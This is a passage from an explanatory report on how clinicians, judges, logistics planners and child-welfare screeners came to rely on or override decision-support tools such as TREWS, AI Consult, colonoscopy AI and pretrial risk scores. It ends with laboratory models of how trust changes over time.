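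The 2023 figure of 13 percent of alerts acknowledged comes from the same commentary, which attributes it to fatigue and workload as much as to the model's failures. Ignoring the alerts may also have been fairly sensible. If one alert in 46 is right, a nurse who ignores them all is wrong only once in 46 times and will rarely see evidence of the mistake. But the patient in that one case may die, so a hospital can't accept this as a solution.

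### How clinicians used TREWS

Johns Hopkins developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, or TREWS, and introduced it at two academic and three community hospitals, one after another, starting in 2017. Before each launch, the team used the hospital's past data to set a threshold that would catch 80 percent of sepsis cases. They met clinicians, recruited local champions and ran the software silently to see how many alerts it would produce. A small group of users then tried it before everyone else.

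The alert is an icon in the clinician's list of patients, not a pop-up. Clinicians who click on it see why the system flagged the patient and are asked whether they think the patient has sepsis, but they don't have to answer.

Between April 2018 and March 2020, TREWS screened 469,419 hospital visits and flagged 31,591 of them, including 82 percent of the visits that researchers later classed as sepsis. Clinicians recorded an answer for 89 percent of the flagged visits, and for 73 percent within three hours. Earlier systems typically got answers to between 6 and 45 percent of their alerts, or needed dedicated staff to review them. Clinicians confirmed 38 percent of the TREWS alerts they answered.

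Henry and colleagues don't give a rate of over-reliance, but it is possible to work out a rough one from their counts:

| Later classification | Clinician confirmed sepsis | Clinician dismissed the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 5,388 | About 2,200 |
| No sepsis | About 5,260 | About 15,400 |

Clinicians therefore dismissed about 29 percent of the alerts for patients with sepsis and confirmed about 25 percent of the alerts for patients without it, which suggests that they neither simply followed the system nor ignored it.

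Both rates are uncertain. Experts disagree about how to identify sepsis from records, and a patient who didn't have it when the doctor dismissed the alert may have developed it later. The classification also depends partly on whether doctors ordered tests and treatment for infection. Doctors who confirm an alert are more likely to order them, which can make the confirmation look right afterwards. TREWS didn't record what doctors thought before they saw the alert, so some may have been confirming their own suspicions.

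The same problem affects the estimate of benefit. Among patients with sepsis, the median time to the first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did. But the comparison group includes patients whose doctors had looked at the alert and judged it wrong, and those doctors had little reason to order antibiotics. Answering the alert within three hours, whatever the answer, was associated with a smaller reduction, of 1.12 hours. This is a fairer comparison, although a doctor who answers quickly may also treat quickly.

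Henry, her senior co-author Suchi Saria and the university are entitled to income from Bayesian Health, which Saria founded and which sells the technology.

### Who answered the alerts

The strongest predictors of whether a clinician answered an alert within three hours related to the clinician rather than the patient. Clinicians who had recently used TREWS were 22 percent more likely to answer in time, as were those who worked in the emergency department. Clinicians were less likely to answer when there had been many alerts on the same unit in the previous 24 hours, which is consistent with alert fatigue.

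Recent use may build trust through familiarity, but people who like a tool also use it more. Emergency department staff may also have more use for a prompt because they get more alerts, spend more time in the electronic record and know less about each patient.

Clinicians were more likely to dismiss correct sepsis alerts in the evening or at night, and when the patient was younger, lacked the typical symptoms or was severely ill in general. An early warning could help most when a patient lacks the typical symptoms, because a doctor probably won't notice the sepsis unaided.

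Recent users and emergency staff dismissed fewer of these true cases. They may have had better judgment, or they may have been readier to confirm any alert. Researchers would need to know who wrongly confirmed alerts to tell which, but Henry and colleagues analysed only wrongful dismissals. They left over-reliance, such as prescribing too many antibiotics in response to alerts, to later work.

### How their trust formed

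For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022), Henry, Kornfield and colleagues interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at a 285-bed community hospital. The first interviews took place in October 2018, when TREWS had been in use for 11 months in the emergency department and six months on the wards.

None of them fully understood the machine learning, and some wrongly believed the system just checked whether measurements had crossed fixed limits, but this didn't put them off. They said an explanation of its reasoning in an individual case wouldn't change their decision, and they had little time to look at one anyway.

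They trusted the system because they had watched how it behaved with different kinds of patient, and because a colleague or head of department had recommended it or they had read about its testing. They also valued being able to question the developers and adjust how sensitive the alerts were. One said that a doctor who uses a tool is "applying the judgment of the creators of that tool", which is close to what Lee and See call trust in a tool's purpose.

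The previous alert's flaws probably helped as well. It kept flagging patients after doctors had ruled sepsis out. One doctor called it "irritating", and every clinician interviewed preferred TREWS. Like Charlton with his paper maps, they were comparing the new tool with a poor alternative.

At the clinicians' request, the developers set TREWS to raise an alert only after a sign of organ damage appeared. This gave up some early warning but let doctors verify alerts at the bedside, a compromise similar to the F-16's nuisance budget. When asked what would persuade them to act before symptoms appeared, clinicians suggested evidence from clinical trials, or the experience of dismissing an alert and later learning that the patient had sepsis. A hospital could provide the second kind of evidence by telling clinicians what happened to the patients whose alerts they dismissed.

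Some clinicians worried about the opposite error, that colleagues would let the tool decide and stop assessing patients for themselves. One claimed to have seen this happen. All the interviewees used TREWS at a single hospital where adoption was high, so the interviews can show why trust formed there but not how often it forms.

### Sepsis tools in 2025 and 2026

The records behind the TREWS studies end in March 2020, and the Michigan evaluation tested the first version of Epic's model. In 2022 Epic released version 2, which each hospital can tune to its own patients. By August 2025, 95 health organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024) had found the original no better than a random alert on some measures in two county emergency departments.

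Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 on 227,091 visits in four American health systems. Its area under the curve was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original on the same patients. This is a real improvement, but it doesn't solve the problem of false alerts. The researchers set the threshold in each system so that the model caught 60 percent of cases, and the share of warnings that proved right depended heavily on how they counted:

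| What counts as a correct warning | Share correct across the four systems |
|---|---|
| A flagged patient develops sepsis at some point in the stay, counting each patient once | 13–26% |
| Sepsis follows within 12 hours, counting every score above the threshold | 3–5% |
| Sepsis follows within 4 hours, counting every score above the threshold | 2–4% |

By the middle measure, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case caught. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for the same patient, which reduces interruptions but does not make the remaining alerts more accurate. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports about 24 false alerts for every true one when counting individual predictions, and describes this as probably unsustainable in routine care.

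The difference in counting also makes TREWS look better than it should against the old Epic model. Henry and colleagues compared the 38 percent of TREWS alerts that clinicians confirmed, counted once per patient visit, with Epic's one in 46, which counts individual alerts. Counted once per visit and judged by the later classification, about 25 percent of TREWS alerts were right. That is at the top of the range for Epic's version 2, although TREWS caught more cases. The definitions of sepsis and the patients also differed, so the two can't be ranked precisely.

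In April, the US medical device regulator, the FDA (2026), cleared Bayesian Health's sepsis device, the commercial form of TREWS. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* explains that this type of clearance means the FDA considers a device substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The clearance doesn't show whether clinicians at a new hospital will use the system as much as those at Johns Hopkins did.

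### AI Consult in Nairobi

Sepsis tools warn about one condition, while AI Consult, which runs on a large language model, gives feedback on almost everything a clinician does during a visit. Penda Health, a network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, developed it for its clinical officers, who treat patients of all ages and have three years of academic training and a one-year internship.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of an AI advice tool. In the first, released in February 2024, clinicians clicked a button to ask for advice. Penda's reviewers checked 100 cases and judged most of the advice good and none of it unsafe, but clinicians used the tool in only about 60 percent of visits and often ignored correct advice.

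The second version checks the notes without being asked, whenever the clinician finishes a section such as the diagnosis or the prescription. It responds with a traffic light:

- Green means no concerns and appears as a tick.
- Yellow means moderate concerns and appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red means a serious safety problem. It appears as a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge, but the clinician can then leave the decision unchanged.

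Penda adjusted the thresholds repeatedly. Early versions showed red whenever part of a patient's history was missing, which would have required far more note-taking than the clinics could manage. The tool originally had no green tick, so clinicians waited in case a warning was coming. Penda also considered checking the notes only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had usually explained the plan, and it was awkward to take it back.

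### From weak uptake to regular use

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the second version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran silently and logged the warnings it would have shown. Penda could therefore see how often problems disappeared when clinicians saw no warning, which is rarely possible from logs.

Its main measure was the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the last check of at least one part of the visit was still red. At the start, this share was 35 to 40 percent in both groups, and clinicians who could see the warnings were resolving hardly any more problems than those who couldn't.

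Penda traced this to practical problems rather than distrust. The tool had slowed down because many clinicians were using it at once, and its responses often arrived too late. Some clinicians wrote up their notes after the patient had already gone to collect medicine. In the early weeks, red warnings also did not always appear on the screen. A baby with low oxygen died during this period after the tool had issued several red warnings, and it is unclear whether the clinician ever saw them.

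Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds, and in March Penda began what it calls active deployment. Respected clinicians at each clinic showed colleagues how they used the tool and where it fell short, a role like that of Land Warrior's "points of light". Teams discussed real cases in which a red warning had improved a patient's care. Managers praised clinicians who did well and told each one their left-in-red rate and how it compared with their peers', which surprised many of them. Clinicians also got individual coaching, including on writing notes while the patient was still in the room.

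The share of visits left in red fell to 20 percent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40 percent among those without it. Because the groups were randomly chosen, something about the tool and its deployment almost certainly caused the difference. The trial can't separate the effects of the champions, the feedback, the faster software and a few more weeks of practice, because every clinician with the tool got all of them at about the same time.

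Not all clinicians kept improving. The tenth with the lowest rates of visits left in red went from about 20 percent to none. Those with the highest rates improved at first but then slipped back, and Korom and colleagues suspect that they had generally disengaged.

### What happened to errors

Korom and colleagues had 108 doctors rate the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The reduction in errors compared with clinicians who lacked it was mostly greater after active deployment began:

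| Type of error | Reduction in first month | Reduction in main period |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

In the first month, the reductions in diagnosis and treatment errors were small enough to be due to chance. In the main period, the tool prevented about one treatment error for every 14 visits. The doctors who reviewed the notes agreed only moderately on what counted as an error, and they could judge only what clinicians had written down. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement, especially in history-taking, may reflect fuller records rather than better care.

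Patients didn't report a clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8 percent of those whose clinician had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance, and fewer than 40 percent of patients answered. Visits with the tool also took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

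Clinicians with the tool rated it more favourably than their behaviour suggested. All 36 who answered a survey said it improved their care, and three-quarters said the improvement was substantial. But another 21 didn't respond, and the group as a whole still left one visit in five in red.

Some of those visits may have been left in red for good reason. The doctors' ratings show how often there was an error at each final colour:

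| Final colour | Visits with a diagnosis error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 21% | 34% |

The colours were informative, so clinicians were right to take more notice of red. But more than half of the diagnoses left in red contained no significant error by the doctors' standard, so it isn't obvious that clinics should aim to leave none in red. A clinician who is ranked against colleagues on this rate has a reason to follow the tool even when it is wrong. The green tick may mislead more clinicians, because a third of the treatments itGmarked as fine contained an error. Penda's safety reports include no case in which the tool's advice caused harm, but Korom and colleagues didn't measure how often the advice led clinicians to abandon a correct decision.

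Clinicians also seem to have learned from the warnings. The share of visits in which the first check was red fell from 45 to 35 percent among those with the tool and hardly changed among the others. Those with the tool were avoiding some problems before it could flag them, though they may partly have learned to write notes that it would not flag. The trial did not test whether they would do as well if Penda took the tool away.

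### Colonoscopy and the loss of skill

Researchers can use colonoscopy to test what happens when doctors work without the tool. A doctor inspects the bowel with a camera while AI software marks possible growths on the screen. The usual measure of skill is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Patients of doctors with higher detection rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

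In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and in the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4 percent after (145 of 648). The fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be chance but could be fairly small. It remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences.

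A plausible explanation is that doctors get used to waiting for the AI to draw a box around a polyp, and search less thoroughly when there is no box. An earlier experiment by Troya and colleagues found that doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when AI was marking polyps.

But this was a before-and-after comparison, not a randomised trial. The patients may have differed between the two periods, the season changed, and detection may have been falling for some other reason. A comparison with similar centres that hadn't introduced AI would have helped. The review's search found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI.

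Norwegian researchers have since looked for a lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
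|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced group while they had it. Once it was removed, neither group's performance differed significantly from before they had used it. Six of the 13 doctors did worse than before, five did better and two did about the same, which is roughly what ordinary variation would produce.

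This study isn't a replication of the Polish one and doesn't refute it. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their work without it, while the Norwegians had stopped using it entirely. The Norwegian measure also leaves out the smallest polyps, so it would miss a decline in finding those. And AI hadn't raised the experienced Norwegians' detection rate. Pedersen and colleagues think some of them may have been averse to it. Doctors who never came to rely on the software would have been little affected by losing it.

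Two other studies offer weak evidence against a loss of skill. Okumura and colleagues found that doctors' detection rates without AI did not fall after its introduction, and that doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. But the study lasted three years, long enough that ordinary experience could have hidden a loss. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better on quality measures than those who had trained conventionally, but the study included only six doctors.

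Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. That would be little help to a clinic that keeps the software, because its doctors would still be less skilled when it broke down and less able to notice a growth that it had missed.

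## Logistics planners, judges and child-welfare screeners

People who use decision-support tools in offices often have aims that the tool leaves out. A planner may care how tired a driver is, and a judge may think a 19-year-old deserves a second chance, even if the tool is right about the best route or the risk of another crime. By contrast, a doctor who dismisses a sepsis alert shares its designers' aim of catching sepsis early, but thinks the alert is wrong about this patient.

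Reliance developed differently in three kinds of office work. Logistics planners came to trust an AI planning system over several years, despite knowing its faults. Judges in Kentucky changed their bail decisions when the state made risk scores mandatory, but more than half of the change disappeared within five years. Child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania followed a risk score selectively, and were less likely to follow it when a software fault had made the score wrong.

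### Planners and their drivers

Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2025), in *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI*, studied logistics experts who had worked with an AI planning system for several years, some of them since its introduction. The freight company DB Schenker supported the research. Kahr's doctoral thesis, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), describes the study as a qualitative case study based on interviews. The evidence that trust grew therefore comes from people's memories rather than repeated measurements, and it may leave out planners who gave up on the system and left.

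The experts had come to trust the system even though they could clearly describe its flaws. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the research, gives some reasons. Planners could adjust the system's routes, which gave them a sense of control and of responsibility for making it work. They also saw it as a way to reduce their workload rather than as a replacement for them.

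This makes sense if errors are easy to correct. A planner who spots a bad route before the lorry leaves loses a few minutes and learns something about the system. A Patriot crew that believed a false missile symbol had no chance to correct the mistake. In Kahr's laboratory studies, too, people became more tolerant of an AI's errors as they got used to it, but Kahr warns that this tolerance may not always be appropriate.

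Frequent attempts to improve the system hindered trust, as did its inconsistencies. Kahr and colleagues report that the changes made the system harder to understand and control. After an update, a planner's knowledge of where a system goes wrong may be out of date. Engineers' fixes to Land Warrior, by contrast, helped to win soldiers over, but the soldiers had asked for many of those changes and could see what they did.

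To protect their colleagues' well-being, the planners also overrode decisions they knew were correct. Suppose the system's plan takes 40 hours of driving in total but gives one driver all the unpleasant stops, and the planner shares them out, which adds 20 minutes. The override would count as under-reliance in a log, because the planner rejected the plan that was better by the system's own measure. But the planner might trust the system's arithmetic completely and use it to see how much driving time the fairer plan would add.

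### Bail scores in Kentucky

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home before trial and on what conditions. A pretrial risk score estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again. Kentucky made these scores mandatory in 2011 but left the decision to the judge.

A 2018 study by Megan Stevenson, a law professor, found that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the change (The Intercept, 2020). The effect was greater for defendants whom the tool rated as low or moderate risk. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the increase had disappeared. Stevenson said that judges "were going back to their prior ways".

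The judges may never have had much trust in the scores, and may have complied at first because the law was new and people were watching. Or they may have lost trust because experience misled them. A judge who releases someone because of a low score will probably hear about it if that person is arrested again, but nobody can show the judge that a person held in jail would have behaved well. After a few years of this, even an accurate score could look bad. Release rates don't show which explanation is right.

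Kentucky's judges did respond to advice in the early years. Albright, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, was able to estimate the effect because judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In marginal cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent. Albright suggests that the recommendation reduced judges' liability for mistakes. If so, a judge might follow the advice without thinking it any better than their own opinion, because they could point to it if the defendant committed another crime.

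### Sentencing scores in Virginia

Virginia introduced risk scores for a later decision, how to sentence people convicted of serious crimes. In 1994 its legislature had lengthened sentences for violent offenders and, to free up prison beds, set a goal of keeping 25 percent of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison. From July 2002, courts across the state used a score to identify which nonviolent offenders to keep out. The score covered people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences for whom the state's sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison.

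A probation officer or prosecutor filled in a worksheet and added up points for things like age, employment and previous convictions. If the total was below a cutoff, the officer ticked a box on the cover sheet recommending an alternative punishment. For some defendants this meant probation, and for those facing prison it could mean a shorter stay in jail.

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, measured the effect of the tick by comparing defendants just below the cutoff with those just above it. The two groups were almost alike in age, criminal record and recommended sentence, so the tick is the most likely reason for any difference in how courts treated them. Defendants just above the cutoff, who didn't get the tick, were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent longer.

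Judges followed the recommendation in 44 percent of the cases that had one. On its own, this figure can easily exaggerate the score's influence, because many of these defendants would have received a lighter punishment anyway. The 6-point difference is a better measure of the tick's effect, although it applies only to people near the cutoff and counts only whether they were locked up.

The policy didn't achieve its aims. Sentences fell for low-risk defendants and rose for high-risk ones, leaving the overall rate of imprisonment for nonviolent offenders unchanged. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and their main estimate was an increase of about one percentage point. Judges appeared to use the scores less over time, which Stevenson and Doleac take to mean that the judges did not find them useful.

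### What the judges wanted

Judges disagreed with the tool mainly about young defendants. Being under 30 added 13 points to a defendant's score, while five or more previous spells in jail or prison added only nine. Youth carried that weight because young people are statistically more likely to reoffend. But courts have long treated the young as less to blame, and judges continued to do so.

Stevenson and Doleac estimated how much the scores worsened the position of defendants under 23 compared with older ones, and simulated what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation:

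| Change for defendants under 23, relative to older ones | What happened | With full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of going to jail or prison | 4 percentage points higher | 15 percentage points higher |
| Length of sentence | 12% longer | 53% longer |

Young defendants therefore got about a quarter of the extra punishment that the scores would have given them.

Judges also have careers to protect. In Virginia, the legislature decides every eight years whether to reappoint them. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that they face worse consequences for releasing someone who commits another crime than for locking up someone who wouldn't have committed one. The American Constitution Society's *ACS Releases Roadblock to Reform* (2018), which announced a report by the same two researchers, argues that the politics of choosing judges in Kentucky and Virginia undermined the reforms by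 rewarding judges for seeming tough on crime.

Political pressure can also lead judges to rely on a risk score. Virginia's separate score for sex offenders could only raise the upper limit of the recommended sentence. After the state introduced it, however, people convicted of rape became 5 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences fell by about 24 percent. Stevenson and Doleac think a low score gave judges political cover for leniency, which is close to Albright's explanation for Kentucky. If they are right, judges took a score that didn't raise the limit as support for a lighter sentence, although it was never meant as advice.

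*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2025) links judges' use of pretrial scores to their concerns about legitimacy, which a more accurate score might not resolve.

Doubts about accuracy may also have contributed. Even under ideal conditions, Stevenson and Doleac's own predictions explained less than 3 percent of the variation in who reoffended. The score could still sort defendants into higher and lower risk, but it isn't clear how much it added to what judges already knew.

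It is also unclear how many of the decisions judges made themselves. Almost nine in ten felony convictions in Virginia came from guilty pleas, and prosecutors often negotiated the sentence as part of the deal. Only about 70 percent of defendants who seemed eligible for the nonviolent score received one. Some of the others were probably not eligible, but officials at the state's sentencing commission said staff were less likely to fill in the worksheet when a plea deal had already fixed the sentence.

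### The fault in Allegheny County

Judges in Virginia usually had a correctly calculated score and sometimes rejected it. Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, received some scores that had been miscalculated.

When somebody calls to report possible abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to send an investigator to the family. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which works as follows:

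1. It pulls records on everyone connected with the call, such as previous contact with child welfare, criminal history and use of public benefits.
2. One model predicts whether the authorities will remove each child from home, and another predicts whether somebody will report the child again.
3. The tool converts each prediction into a score from 1 to 20 and shows the call worker the highest one for any child in the family.
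4. If a child's score for removal is 18 or more, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in". The worker then needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

The tool changed which calls the county investigated. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, examined 11,802 calls from before and after its introduction, leaving out those that the law required the county to investigate. The county investigated about 45 percent of calls in both periods, probably because it had no staff to do more. But among families whose correctly calculated score would have triggered the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent. The increase lasted until the data ended in December 2017, but that is only 17 months, and a decline as slow as Kentucky's might not have shown up yet.

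Some time after the launch, the county discovered that the software was filling in some of the records as zero. A parent's history could vanish from the calculation, for example. Most of the scores on workers' screens were still correct or close to it, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated what each score should have been and compared it with what the worker saw and did:

| What the worker saw | Whether it was right | Share investigated |
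|---|---|---|
| Score of 11 to 15 | Too low | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | Correct or too high | About 30% |
| Mandatory label | All cases | 66% |
| Mandatory label | Label was wrong | 57% |

If workers had blindly followed the displayed score, the first two rows would be the same. Families whose correct score would have triggered the mandatory label were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score appeared, even if it was more than 12 points too low. The investigators who then visited families mostly agreed with these choices. Among investigated families in the 11-to-15 range, they opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15 percent of the others.

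Workers did less well with scores that were too high. They were more sceptical of these scores only at the top of the scale, and even there they investigated 57 percent of the families wrongly given a mandatory label. De-Arteaga and colleagues give no separate rate for correct labels. If one label in five was wrong, the overall rate of 66 percent implies a rate of about 68 percent for correct labels ((66 − 0.2 × 57) ÷ 0.8), 11 points higher than for wrong ones. Some of the wrongly labelled families had scores just under the limit and may have needed a visit anyway, but others may have been investigated because of a software fault.

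De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a Maryland study of recommended sentences that people had miscalculated. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high, but were more likely to follow ones that were too low for violent offences. The call workers, by contrast, were better at catching scores that were too low. A call worker probably fears missing a child in danger more than making an unnecessary visit, so people may be best at catching the errors they most want to avoid.

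### What the call workers could see

Besides the score, the call workers had what they heard on the call, and they could look up the family in the county's database, which held the correct history even when the score had left it out. The planners of the Minab strike did not have easy access to the correct record.

They had also done the job without a score before 2016, so they knew how to read the records. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. The field studies of trust don't answer this. De Jong (2026) points out in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that studies like Kahr's measure whether people rely on AI appropriately over time, not whether they can still make the judgment alone. The Polish colonoscopy results are a reason to check whether they can.

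The tool showed scores without explanations. A list of the inputs might have exposed the fault, because a worker could have seen a zero where the database showed three earlier reports. But workers might also have treated the list as a summary and not opened the database.

The workers may not have noticed any particular error. A worker who hears a frightening account over the phone will send an investigator whether the score is 12 or 19, so the figures would be much the same as if workers had spotted wrong scores.

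The recalculated scores could also include information that staff learned only because the worker had chosen to investigate, such as that a different adult was the perpetrator. This would make the worker look more perceptive than he or she was. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that such changes in the information about a family probably affected the scores less than the fault did.

### Doubting the score or disagreeing with its aim

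De-Arteaga and colleagues add another reason logs are a poor measure of trust. The tool predicts risk, which is only one of the things a call worker has to consider. A worker can believe a high score and still not send anyone, perhaps because an investigator visited the family last week.

A simple model shows why it's so hard to tell from a log what an override means. Suppose a judge jails a defendant when the expected harm from release, *pH*, is greater than the burden of jail, *C*. Here *p* is the chance of a new crime, *H* is the harm it would do, and *C* includes the damage to the defendant's life. The judge therefore chooses jail when *p* is greater than *C*/*H*.

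Say that this threshold is normally 30 percent, and that the score puts a 20-year-old's risk at 45 percent. Two judges both release him:

- The first thinks the score is wrong and that his real risk is 20 percent, which is below the threshold.
- The second accepts the 45 percent but thinks that jail does twice as much damage to someone so young, which raises the threshold to 60 percent.

Better evidence that the score is accurate could change the first judge's mind, but it would make no difference to the second, who already believes the score.

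The most direct way to tell distrust of the score from a different aim is to ask each judge to estimate the risk. The pattern of overrides can also help. In Virginia, overrides were concentrated among young defendants, although the score already took age into account. That suggests the judges had a different aim, and Stevenson and Doleac interpret it that way because leniency towards the young is such an old practice. But judges who thought the score gave too much weight to age would produce the same pattern, so some of the overrides could still reflect distrust.

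If the disagreement is about aims, someone has to decide whose aim takes priority. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that strict adherence to Virginia's recommendations would have reduced imprisonment overall but lengthened sentences for young people. Accuracy tests cannot determine whether that trade-off is a good one.

Organisations can also make it harder to disagree with a tool. A Virginia judge who ignored the tick and chose an ordinary sentence was still within the guidelines and didn't have to explain the decision. An Allegheny call worker needed a supervisor's approval to ignore a mandatory label. Stevenson and Doleac argue that risk scores are unlikely to deliver reform unless there is a meaningful penalty for departing from the recommendations. A penalty would probably have slowed the fade in Kentucky, but a stricter rule in Allegheny would have sent investigators to more of the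 families the fault had wrongly flagged.

Sometimes it is easier to change the tool. If a logistics company added limits on drivers' workloads to its planning system, planners would have less reason to override it. Taking age out of Virginia's score would have made it less accurate, but judges might have followed it more often.

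## How experience changes trust, and why early opinions mislead

In the office cases, logistics planners came to trust their system over several years, while Kentucky's judges gradually returned to their old habits. Laboratory experiments give a fairly consistent account of how trust responds to a tool's successes and failures, which helps explain why trust builds slowly and first impressions are so unstable. But much of the difference between opinions during testing and opinions in later use has other causes, such as changes in the tool, the work or the people surveyed.

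### Successes and failures

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes a 1992 experiment in which Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant over three days. Participants could set two pumps and a heater to automatic or manual control, and they rated their trust after each trial. Trust rose slightly while the pumps worked and dropped sharply on the two trials when a pump failed. Trust on each trial also depended on trust on the trial before, so it changed gradually rather than starting afresh.

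Yang and colleagues measured these changes more finely. They showed 75 adults a series of pictures and then tested their memory with 40 pairs, each containing one picture from the series. For each pair, participants chose a picture, saw a computer's recommendation, made a final choice and learned whether it was right. They then rated their trust in the computer from 0 to 100. The computer was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the group.

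| Computer's advice | Participant's first answer | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | −3.7 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |

A failure lowered trust roughly two to four times as much as a success raised it. If a failure lowers trust by 4 points and a success raises it by 1.5, a tool has to be right about 73 percent of the time to keep trust from falling (4 ÷ 5.5). By the last pair, average trust was 57 in the group whose computer was right 70 percent of the time, compared with 74 and 82 in the other two groups.

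Trust also fell less when participants ignored the wrong advice and got the answer right. The logistics planners similarly tolerated errors that they could correct in time. This tolerance is risky, because an error that somebody happens to catch is as much evidence about the tool's reliability as one that does damage.

Correct advice raised participants' trust most when they had been wrong. A tool that only agrees with a skilled operator may therefore gain trust slowly, while finding one thing the operator missed can raise trust a lot, as when Maven marked a person in the bushes whom none of the analysts had seen.

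### A model of trust over time

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, turned these regularities into a simple model. They represent a person's trust as a beta distribution, a probability curve between 0 and 1, whose shape depends on two running totals. Good experience adds to *a* and bad experience adds to *b*. The model's prediction is the mean of the curve:

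trust = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

Each success adds *s* to *a*, and each failure adds *f* to *b*. The starting values of *a* and *b* represent what the person thinks of the tool before using it. For most people, *f* is larger than *s*.

Suppose an operator starts with *a* = 6 and *b* = 4, and that *s* = 1 and *f* = 3:

| | *a* | *b* | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before first use | 6 | 4 | 0.60 |
| After ten successes | 16 | 4 | 0.80 |
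| After one failure | 16 | 7 | 0.70 |
| After twelve more successes | 28 | 7 | 0.80 |

It takes twelve successes to make up for the failure, although a failure counts for only three times as much as a success.

If the failure had come after 100 successes instead of ten, trust would have fallen only from 0.96 to 0.94. Regaining the lost trust would take about 80 more successes, but the operator might hardly notice such a small loss.

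If the tool had failed on its first use, trust would have dropped from 0.60 to 0.46, and an operator surveyed that afternoon would have been unhappy with it. Yet after 100 successes and one failure, trust would be 0.94 regardless of their order. Because each event affects trust so much at the start, early opinions can be a poor guide even when people respond sensibly to what they see.

With long use, trust in a tool that is right a fraction *r* of the time approaches *rs* / (*rs* + (1 − *r*)*f*), which is 0.75 in this example if the tool is right 90 percent of the time. This limit does not depend on initial trust, so an enthusiast and a sceptic who react to events in the same way end up with the same level of trust.

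Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who had spent about an hour on a simulated surveillance task with four drones and rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The model used each person's first ten ratings and then one in every ten, together with the other participants' data. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for a simplified version of Lee and Moray's model.

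The model didn't fit everyone. Some people's trust swung up and down throughout, and four of the 39 almost always reported very low trust. In a small trial with a squad of nine, one such person would noticeably lower the average trust.

### What the model leaves out

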